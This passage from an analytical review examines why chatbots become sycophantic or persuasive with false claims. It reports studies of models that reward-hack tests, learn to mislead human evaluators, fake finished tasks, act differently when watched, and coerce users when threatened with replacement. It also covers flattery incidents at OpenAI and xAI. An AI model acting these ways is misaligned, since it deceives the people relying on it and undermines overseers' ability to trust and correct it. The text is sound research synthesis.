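One explanation is that cheating taught these models to pursue reward by any means, and that they resort to blackmail in a new setting because they still have that goal. The researchers tested this indirectly by changing a few words in the training prompt. Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as "aligned behavior in this case". It still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score was close to that of models that had never cheated. Dubiński and colleagues report that such permission reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's experiments.

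This is hard to explain if the reward itself created a goal, because successful cheating earned the same reward with or without permission. The persona theory explains it more easily, because cheating with permission, like writing insecure code on request, isn't a sign of bad character. Someone could reply that the model given permission learned a different goal, which was to follow the prompt. But then the goal it learned would depend on how it interpreted its own behaviour as well as on what earned reward.

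*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that the effects of even harmless training can spread in this way. When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned to profess unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, it began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training it to profess popular tastes did not have this effect. It is hard to see what goal a model could learn from recorder music that would also make it malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treated the odd answers as a sign of bad intent and moved away from its usual helpful character.

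They also found that telling the model during training that it was a "malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced how far the effects of training on odd tastes, insecure code and reward hacking spread to other behaviour. They think the prompt made the examples less surprising, so training changed the model's general behaviour less. They illustrated this by training a model on mathematics answers in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the researchers removed the prompt.

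Jose and Stastny obtained stronger evidence by changing what a model associated with cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained Llama on about 19,000 invented documents in which AIs that cheat on tests also judge moral questions by their consequences. When this model later learned to cheat, it too gave more weight to consequences. Neither training on the documents nor learning to cheat had this effect on its own. The documents' description of cheaters therefore partly determined how learning to cheat changed the model's other behaviour.

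Jose and Stastny were less successful at breaking the existing association between cheating and misalignment. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association instead. What a model says about its values may therefore be a poor guide to how it will change with further training.

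Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the spread depends on what a model was like before the narrow training. Misalignment spread unevenly across questions, and the models' internal activity on each question before the training helped to predict how misaligned their answers would be afterwards. We would expect this if the training drew on associations the models already had.

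Permission does not always prevent the spread. Jose and Stastny note that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute reproduced the spread from reward hacking but found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested. In a smaller experiment, permission seems to have confined even the cheating itself to the training prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two Qwen models that exploited a loophole almost every time when the training prompt pointed it out, and hardly ever without that sentence. Those models had learned a response to a prompt and showed no sign of pursuing reward more widely.

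### Training on sycophancy itself

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether sycophancy can make a model malicious, as insecure code and odd tastes can. They fine-tuned open models from OpenAI and Alibaba on sycophantic answers, then tested them on popular misconceptions, harmful requests, open-ended questions such as what they would do with power, and factual questions on which they might lie. Misalignment rose by less than 5 percentage points on every measure compared with the original models.

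This is good evidence that learning to agree with people doesn't make a model generally malicious. It is weaker evidence against a goal of winning approval, because expressing hostility to humanity wouldn't serve that goal. A few questions came closer to testing for it by asking which company had made the model while indicating what the user would prefer, so a model seeking approval might have lied. But Baek and colleagues did not test whether the models exaggerated their achievements or concealed failures, which are the most likely behaviours for a model with that goal.

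Different training methods also limit the comparison with Williams and colleagues. Baek and colleagues trained their models to imitate finished sycophantic answers, whereas Williams and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewarded whatever pleased the user and left the model to discover what that was. Imitation gives a model less opportunity to learn that different methods can achieve the same result. But broad change does not require reinforcement learning, since Betley and colleagues produced it with imitation.

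Sycophancy training did improve one other ability. Baek and colleagues first taught the models that AIs include optional labels called type hints in their code only when researchers are testing them. They then wrote programming requests in the style of either researchers or ordinary users. The models with sycophancy training were better at including the labels only for the researchers, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of the four models. This fits a goal of approval, since pleasing people requires noticing who they are. But including the labels didn't please anyone, and the models could have become more sensitive to a writer's style without having such a goal.

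Baek and colleagues propose that some of the alarming behaviour in safety tests is itself sycophancy. On this view, a model that appears to hide bad intentions may be giving researchers the interesting result they seem to want. If so, sycophancy has spread as a goal would, to a new audience and by a method that doesn't look like flattery. Their evidence is indirect. They examined recorded answers in which a model had pretended to share its developers' values, and found that internal signals related to ratings averaged 0.07 when the model believed it was being observed and 0.04 when it believed the conversation was private. The gap was no larger than the standard error of the first figure. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out real scheming.

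Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, also argues that sycophancy and serious misconduct have a common source. Developers train models both to satisfy users and to suspect them of bad intentions, so in his account a model appeases users under normal conditions and coerces them when it faces a threat such as replacement. In 3,000 trials with four models, he changed only how the prompt described the model's relationship with people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that produced enough coercive replies to compare, and its rate fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. This shows that the description affects coercion, but it could do so even if coercion and sycophancy have different causes. If the two were one strategy, training that strengthened sycophancy should also make coercion more common, but Baek and colleagues' tests did not include threats like Hryszko's.

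### Which kinds of training spread

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking as "highly generalizable", which is true of some experiments. But the same cheating can spread to other behaviour widely or barely at all, depending on how the training prompt presents it, so the amount of reward doesn't determine how far misconduct spreads. The harmfulness of the training examples doesn't determine it either, since training a model to prefer bad music led to more malice than training it to be sycophantic.

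Two differences may explain why sycophancy spread so little. People associate flattery with weakness or ambition more than with cruelty, so a model that learned about flatterers from human writing would be unlikely to become cruel when trained to flatter. The persona-vector experiments, in which flattery and evil had separate directions inside the network, are consistent with this. Sycophantic answers are also less surprising from a chatbot than insecure code or a preference for tuneless recorder music, because chatbots are already somewhat sycophantic. If Tan and colleagues are right about surprise, sycophantic examples should therefore change a model's general character less. Neither explanation has been tested directly, which would require training one model on several kinds of misconduct and measuring beforehand how surprising each was to the model.

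A change of character explains emergent misalignment better than a goal of approval or reward does. It explains why the new misconduct goes unrewarded, why permission can prevent it, and why the documents about cheaters changed which behaviour spread. Williams and colleagues' results don't support either explanation as clearly. A manipulative character would pick out gullible people and lie about a failed booking, but it would also have aims of its own.

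Researchers could help separate the explanations here too by repeating the training on advice about risky actions with a prompt that openly asks for encouragement. They could then test whether the model still lies about bookings without that prompt. If the lying stopped even though the ratings were the same, the original transfer probably came from a change in the model's character. If the lying continued, the ratings would be the more likely cause, and a goal of pleasing users would become more plausible.

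The spread is also less general than we would expect from a settled goal or a single new character. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked it to format its answers like code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

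Dubiński and colleagues call these "conditional personas", characters that appear only when something in the prompt recalls the training. The users who liked red in Williams and colleagues' experiment seem to have acted as a similar cue. The words that give a model permission can also become a cue, which complicates the good results from permission. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When they later used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Permission may work better in companies' reinforcement learning, which uses a model's own answers and usually includes its reasoning. Including the reasoning also reduced misaligned answers in these tests.

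Some of the cues make little sense as part of a plan. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models gave their name as Hitler nearly every time they had a prompt of that kind, and almost never without one. Many also did so when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". These models seem to have responded to the wording of that instruction, whereas a system pursuing an aim should have responded to its meaning.

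## What causes chatbots to persuade with false claims

Some of the false claims chatbots make don't please the user. In 2023, Bing Chat insisted that the year was still 2022 to a user who had asked for a cinema listing. A confident falsehood like this can have at least four causes. The model may not know the fact. Training may have rewarded it for guessing instead of admitting ignorance, or for winning people over whether or not its claims were true. Or the *operator*, the company or person running the chatbot, may have given it instructions that lead to the falsehood.

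These causes can combine, but they have different implications for the dispute about goals. A model that lacks a fact or guesses at it is not necessarily trying to persuade anyone, but a model rewarded for changing people's minds could have learned to pursue that as a goal.

### Wrong answers about voting

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR the day before the November 2026 US midterm elections, reported that chatbots were giving voters wrong information. The article took its error rates from research commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder describes the work in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The researchers asked seven chatbots and AI search tools common questions from Google's search suggestions.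 In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On the how-to-vote questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

The errors don't look like attempts to persuade. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. That could stop people from voting whichever party they supported, and an out-of-date source could explain it. But error rates alone cannot show whether a model lacked the right date or had learned to give a date whether or not it knew the right one. Anthropic objected that part of the research used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards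 may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared those answers with the web version's and found them similar.

NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, which included telling them the user was in a hurry, four listed candidates who matched the user's stated politics. This is closer to capitulation than persuasion, because the user had to push for the recommendation and supplied the political preferences behind it.

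### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model would give a wrong answer rather than say it doesn't know. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of their explanation concerns pretraining. They imagine using a base model as a judge that sorts statements into valid and erroneous ones, on a test with equal numbers of each, and prove that

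error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements / number of erroneous ones) − calibration error.

The last two terms are usually small. A birthday has one correct answer and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to keep the calibration error low. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the judge has no pattern to work from and can do little better than chance. With a misclassification rate near 50%, nearly all the dates the model produces will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

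Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of getting a date right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and "I don't know" would score better. This argument rests on how benchmarks award points, and researchers could test it directly by training copies of one model under the two scoring rules and comparing how often they guess when unsure.

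Preference training may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training can reward a plausible invention more than an admission of uncertainty. However, Kalai and colleagues cite research in which RLHF and DPO reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. As with sycophancy, the effect seems to depend on the question.

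An incentive to guess can explain why a model confidently states a wrong date, but not why it would invent evidence for the date or keep arguing for it.

### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

The largest study of persuasion by chatbots is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*). The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants then rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. They also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims the chatbots made. Professional fact-checkers who rated a sample of the claims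 mostly agreed with its verdicts.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, more than the larger GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1). About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Prompting models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

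Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The table gives the effects of four other changes in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
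|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the most persuasive reply (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the model to fabricate (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims are more a by-product of persuasion than a means of it. Telling a model to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion. Models that made more false claims were also no more persuasive once Hackenburg and colleagues had allowed for the total number of claims. Chatbots seem to persuade by making many claims. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, a chatbot made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all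 conditions. That is about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of accurate ones and start guessing.

The reward model in the first row chose among 12 or more replies at each turn. It did not change the model that wrote them, so the resulting loss of accuracy cannot come from a new goal in that model. Shapira and colleagues' selection test likewise increased agreement without changing the model. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o came from training, but OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed, so nobody outside the company can say whether it had rewarded persuasiveness.

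Later research supports the view that information matters but questions how far the effects extend. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI also won voters over mainly with relevant facts and evidence. It criticizes research on the subject for concentrating on public policy and on American and British participants. The experts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included four world debating champions. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, found much weaker influence. Hackenburg and colleagues had doubted that people would sit through long, dense political conversations outside a paid survey.

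### Training on simulated customers and voters

Hackenburg and colleagues told every model to persuade, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, told theirs to stay truthful and then trained them to win over an audience. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 different people, who compared two messages and picked one. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

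The table shows the results of that second version. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%. GPT-4o judged which messages contained false claims.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
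| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Another changed the death toll in a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Real people also preferred the sales-trained Llama's product descriptions, in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

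The paper's headline figures make the pattern look neater than it is. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%. At rates this low, a few mistakes by the automated judge could affect the result, and the researchers checked the judge on only 20 examples for each of its five categories.

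Two of the results fit the incentive explanation poorly. Llama became more popular on social media while making fewer false claims. Qwen made misrepresentations about 40% more often although its sales barely rose, so fine-tuning a model on its own pitches may reduce accuracy even when the pitches don't become more persuasive. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populist rhetoric also increased, but false claims in campaign statements didn't rise on average. Rewarding success with an audience can therefore increase falsehood, but the effect seems to depend on the model and on what the audience likes.

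### Convincing the evaluator

A company can reward persuasion without meaning to. If it trains a model on people's judgments of whether answers are correct, the model can improve its score either by being right or by seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using programming problems and questions about long reading passages. The researchers knew which answers were right, and they gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program.

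After RLHF, evaluators approved the reading answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and the programs 14 points more often, though correctness barely improved. Evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. The share of wrong reading answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% when the reward came from a model trained on people's votes in Chatbot Arena, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the trained model did so more convincingly. For example, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free academic journals. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to follow, so they relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs passed.

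The best evidence about the cause is a comparison that Wen and colleagues report in an appendix. When they instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This supports the incentive explanation, because only the reward had changed.

This doesn't show that the models were trying to fool anyone. No person rated the programs during training. The researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem, because evaluators usually checked programs with a few easy tests of their own. A program shaped by this reward will fool people who use easy tests, even if the model has learned nothing about people. Training gave the reading models more incentive to learn rhetoric, but their task also required them to argue for their chosen answer.

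Wen and colleagues then tested their own models with a probe that had detected flaws almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write bad code. The probe did little better than guessing. The models may have hidden their errors in a way it couldn't detect, or they may not have represented them as errors at all.

### Indifference to truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines that last question by comparing what a model claims with what it appears to believe. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech meant to influence people without regard for its truth. In the experiment, a shopper asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature, and the assistant has private information about the cheapest item. Sometimes the item has the feature, sometimes it doesn't, and sometimes the assistant isn't told whether it does.

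After RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, Llama 3 8B said that an item had a feature in 67.9% of cases where it did not, up from 11.8% before the training. Where information about the feature was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. More than 80% of the trained model's replies got the top satisfaction rating.

To estimate belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model about the feature in a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated

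Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

On this index, a model scores near 0 if it always asserts what it believes or, like a consistent liar, always asserts the opposite. A score near 1 means that its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about the products.

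This counts against ignorance as the main cause, at least where the assistant had the facts in front of it. But the index doesn't distinguish indifference from a goal. A salesman who answers yes to every question to make a sale would also score near 1, because his answers don't vary with what he believes. So would a machine that had learned to print "yes". Frankfurt's bullshitter also has an aim, to affect what the listener thinks. The doubt about Donne's poem also applies to the multiple-choice answers, since the model gave them separately from its claims.

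### When the operator's instructions are the cause

Liang and colleagues also measured how much an operator can change a chatbot's answers through the prompt, without any training. They told assistants to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with commercial interests. Unverified claims became about 26 percentage points more common in the answers of both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the researchers had not asked for falsehoods.

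Incidents involving xAI's Grok show how much instructions can affect what chatbots say outside the laboratory. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. In some replies, it wrote that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and prevent employees from changing them without review.

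On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to code outside the language model, which had restored old instructions for 16 hours. These included not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, reflecting the tone of the post it was answering, and keeping its replies engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put engagement above its other values and to reinforce views users had already expressed in the thread, including hateful ones.

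In May, the instruction seems to have supplied the topic. The July instructions did not mention Hitler, so the content must have come from users' posts and from the text the model had learned from. The instructions had in effect told Grok to be sycophantic towards whoever was posting, some of whom were extremists. Yudkowsky and Soares count this episode among their evidence for alien drives, but if xAI is right, Grok was doing roughly what its prompt encouraged. xAI does have an interest in blaming a few lines of text instead of its model. It said it had found the responsible lines by experiment, but without published results, outsiders can't tell how the model would have answered the same posts if those lines had been removed.

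### Persuasion where nothing asks for it

In Wen and colleagues' comparison and Liang and colleagues' shop, falsehood rose when training rewarded an audience's approval, as the incentive explanation predicts. El and Zou's results point the same way, less consistently. But Wen and colleagues and El and Zou tested their models only on the kind of task they had trained them for. Those tests can't distinguish a model that has learned to pursue persuasion from one that has learned a style of writing that wins approval, because both would behave the same way. The selective manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments can't settle the question either, since it also appeared where ratings had rewarded it.

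Liang and colleagues also tested their trained models outside the shop, on requests to 100 other kinds of assistant and on political questions. They counted four kinds of misleading language, including unsupported claims and true statements chosen to mislead. All four became more common, by about 4 to 10% outside the shop and 27 to 58% in it. Some of the effect therefore spreads to other settings, but this could happen whether the models had learned a goal of persuading people or a habit of vague, confident writing.

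Other research on dishonesty only hints at how far such effects reach. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites a finding that making just 1% of a model's training examples misaligned reduced its honesty by more than 20%. But in another test from the paper behind that finding, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), the amount of bad data made little difference. Qwen2.5-7B's overall deception score was about 25% in the control condition and between 19% and 25% when bad examples made up 2 to 50% of the data. Those models were also trained on dishonest examples, whereas a model rewarded for persuasion has to learn through trial and error that dishonesty works.

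A better test would give a model trained to sell products a task where sales no longer count. It might list a product's faults for the engineers who will fix them, or compare the product with a rival for someone who wants a neutral summary. The researchers would need to record whether its errors favour the product, as well as how many it makes. A model that had only become careless should make the product look worse about as often as it makes it look better, while a model still trying to sell should err in the product's favour. They would also need a copy fine-tuned on randomly chosen pitches for comparison, because Qwen's misrepresentations increased even when its sales did not.

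Errors in the product's favour could still come from a habit of praising products. To rule that out, the researchers could add a customer who buys only from sellers who admit a product's faults. A model that is trying to make the sale should tell her about the short battery life, while one that praises products out of habit should still leave it out.

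## Whether changing the training removes the behaviour

If training rewards made chatbots sycophantic, changing the rewards should make them less so. Sycophancy should be harder to remove if the chatbots have learned a goal of winning approval. After a correction, it should reappear as another kind of flattery, or in situations that neither the correction nor the tests covered. Companies have been trying to train sycophancy out of their models since 2025, and their attempts provide some evidence on both predictions.

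If a chatbot still flatters users after training meant to correct this, that is weak evidence that it is pursuing a goal, because the training may still be rewarding flattery. Stronger evidence would be that correcting one kind of flattery made another kind more common, even though nothing had rewarded the second kind.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

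OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

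Each change had looked beneficial on its own. As a hypothetical example, suppose the old rewards scored a correction 0.2 higher than an agreeing answer, and each of three changes cut that lead by 0.1. Any one change would leave the correction ahead, but all three together would put the agreeing answer ahead by 0.1.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. The new model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users, liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the users' reaction when it decided to release the model. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate supportive answers more highly, so the A/B tests probably had the same bias as the thumbs-up button.

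The episode fits the incentive explanation, since OpenAI gave users' approval more weight and the model became more flattering. But OpenAI shipped several changes together and reversed them all at once, so it is impossible to tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The rollback also can't show whether retraining a flattering model would remove the behaviour, because OpenAI replaced the model with an older one instead.

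### Repairs and their size

Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy in 2023 by fine-tuning models on synthetic data, as *Room to Reconsider* (2026) notes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a related method that pairs a plain question with the same question from a user who says they like a wrong answer. The model learns to respond to the second prompt as it responded to the first. This adds cases where the user's opinion differs from the truth, which ordinary training may lack. The researchers tested the method on different questions, but users again suggested answers, so the test measured the same form of sycophancy that the training had corrected.

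Another approach is to change the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proposed penalising agreement with false beliefs, and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the grades as a reward signal. On OpenAI's test, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (the 14.5% that Yudkowsky and Soares quote), while GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, the main model's answers were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

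The results on real traffic are more informative because they show that the improvement wasn't confined to a fixed set of test prompts. But if OpenAI judged those answers by a standard similar to the one used in training, both measurements would have missed any flattery that the standard didn't cover. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI said that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower user satisfaction, as we would expect if training incentives cause the behaviour. A company may therefore have a commercial reason not to remove all of it.

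OpenAI made a similar change to discourage its reasoning model from pretending to have finished a job, the behaviour that Greenblatt later described in Anthropic's models. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting this. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 47% in OpenAI's earlier o3 model to 17% in the new one on coding tasks, from 61% to 11% when browsing tools were broken, and from 87% to 9% when a question referred to a missing image. All three tests resembled the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a broader test of whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, the success rate rose only from 44% to 53%. The tests differ in difficulty, but this looks more like a correction that works best on tasks similar to those used in training than the removal of a general motive.

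Changing the preference stage alone may not be enough. Yang and colleagues searched three open models' training data for text that activated a direction inside the model linked to sycophancy. For each model, the four most sycophantic datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers recommend choosing data more carefully at every stage. But Blank and colleagues found that removing the most influential examples did not stop sycophancy from passing to a new model, so careful selection has limits. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues conclude in *FIGS* (2026) that no training-stage fix is yet established. Sycophancy fell by about two-thirds in GPT-5 on OpenAI's own test, so a large reduction is possible, but some of the behaviour remained.

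### What remains in newer models

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it described the model's sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reported mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5.

Independent tests show how much the answer depends on the kind of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often models gave people more praise than their answers deserved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 0.3% of replies on chemistry and 1.3% on economics, but in 41.9% on moral reasoning. On moral reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of replies and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7%. The models mostly praised the user's conclusion, for example as one few people would reach, instead of calling the user clever. A detector built to catch compliments to the person could easily miss this.

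A model's score on one sycophancy test is a weak predictor of its scores on others. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, Syco-bench, with separate tests for behaviours including taking sides, mirroring the user and accepting delusions. Models' scores on these tests correlated only weakly (below 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models on 390 conversations in which a simulated user pressed for a particular answer. For example, the user might want unearned credit or help to justify manipulating test data. An automated judge counted a conversation as a failure if the model gave in, overpraised the user or slanted its advice, even if only in one passage. The failure rate was 26.2% for xAI's Grok 4.6, 27.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five of the eight models failed in roughly half the conversations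 or more, although about two-thirds of the failures were mild.

These figures can't be compared with GPT-5's 5.2%, because the researchers made their scenarios difficult on purpose. They wrote two versions of each, and if another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed only one, they kept the version it failed. The rates show that current models still give in under pressure, but they don't measure how often this happens to ordinary users.

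### Long conversations

The model replied five times in each test conversation, and 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply. An even spread across the five replies would have put 80% there, and the simulated users also pushed harder as they went on. Even so, a test that stopped after one reply would have missed nearly all of these failures.

Medical questions show a similar difference. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), 6.99% of responses in conversations with several turns were sycophantic, compared with 2.53% in single exchanges. The effect varied by model, with the rate rising from 0.15% to 2.69% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking but falling from 0.81% to 0.41% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. *SPINE* (2026) extends such tests to 25 turns and writes each new challenge in response to the model's last reply, since a fixed script can't be adapted to exploit a weak answer.

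A learned goal could explain why sycophancy persists in long conversations after companies have reduced it in short ones. But the content of those conversations may matter more than their length. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a study by Prasad of more than 80,000 trials on six models, in which longer conversations reliably affected sycophancy only in the smaller models. Overall, whether the earlier conversation leaned towards agreement or correction made much more difference than length. A model that continues the pattern of a conversation would behave this way without any goal, and training against sycophancy in short exchanges might do little to stop it.

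### When the correction goes too far

A model can also become less sycophantic by becoming unpleasant. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Pulipaka and colleagues measured this problem separately, using 110 conversations in which the user shared a worry or a personal difficulty. A model failed if it ignored what the user had said, distorted it or tried to make their decision for them. They then repeated all their tests with a system prompt that told the model to put accuracy first, and with a balanced prompt that also asked for warmth.

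| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |

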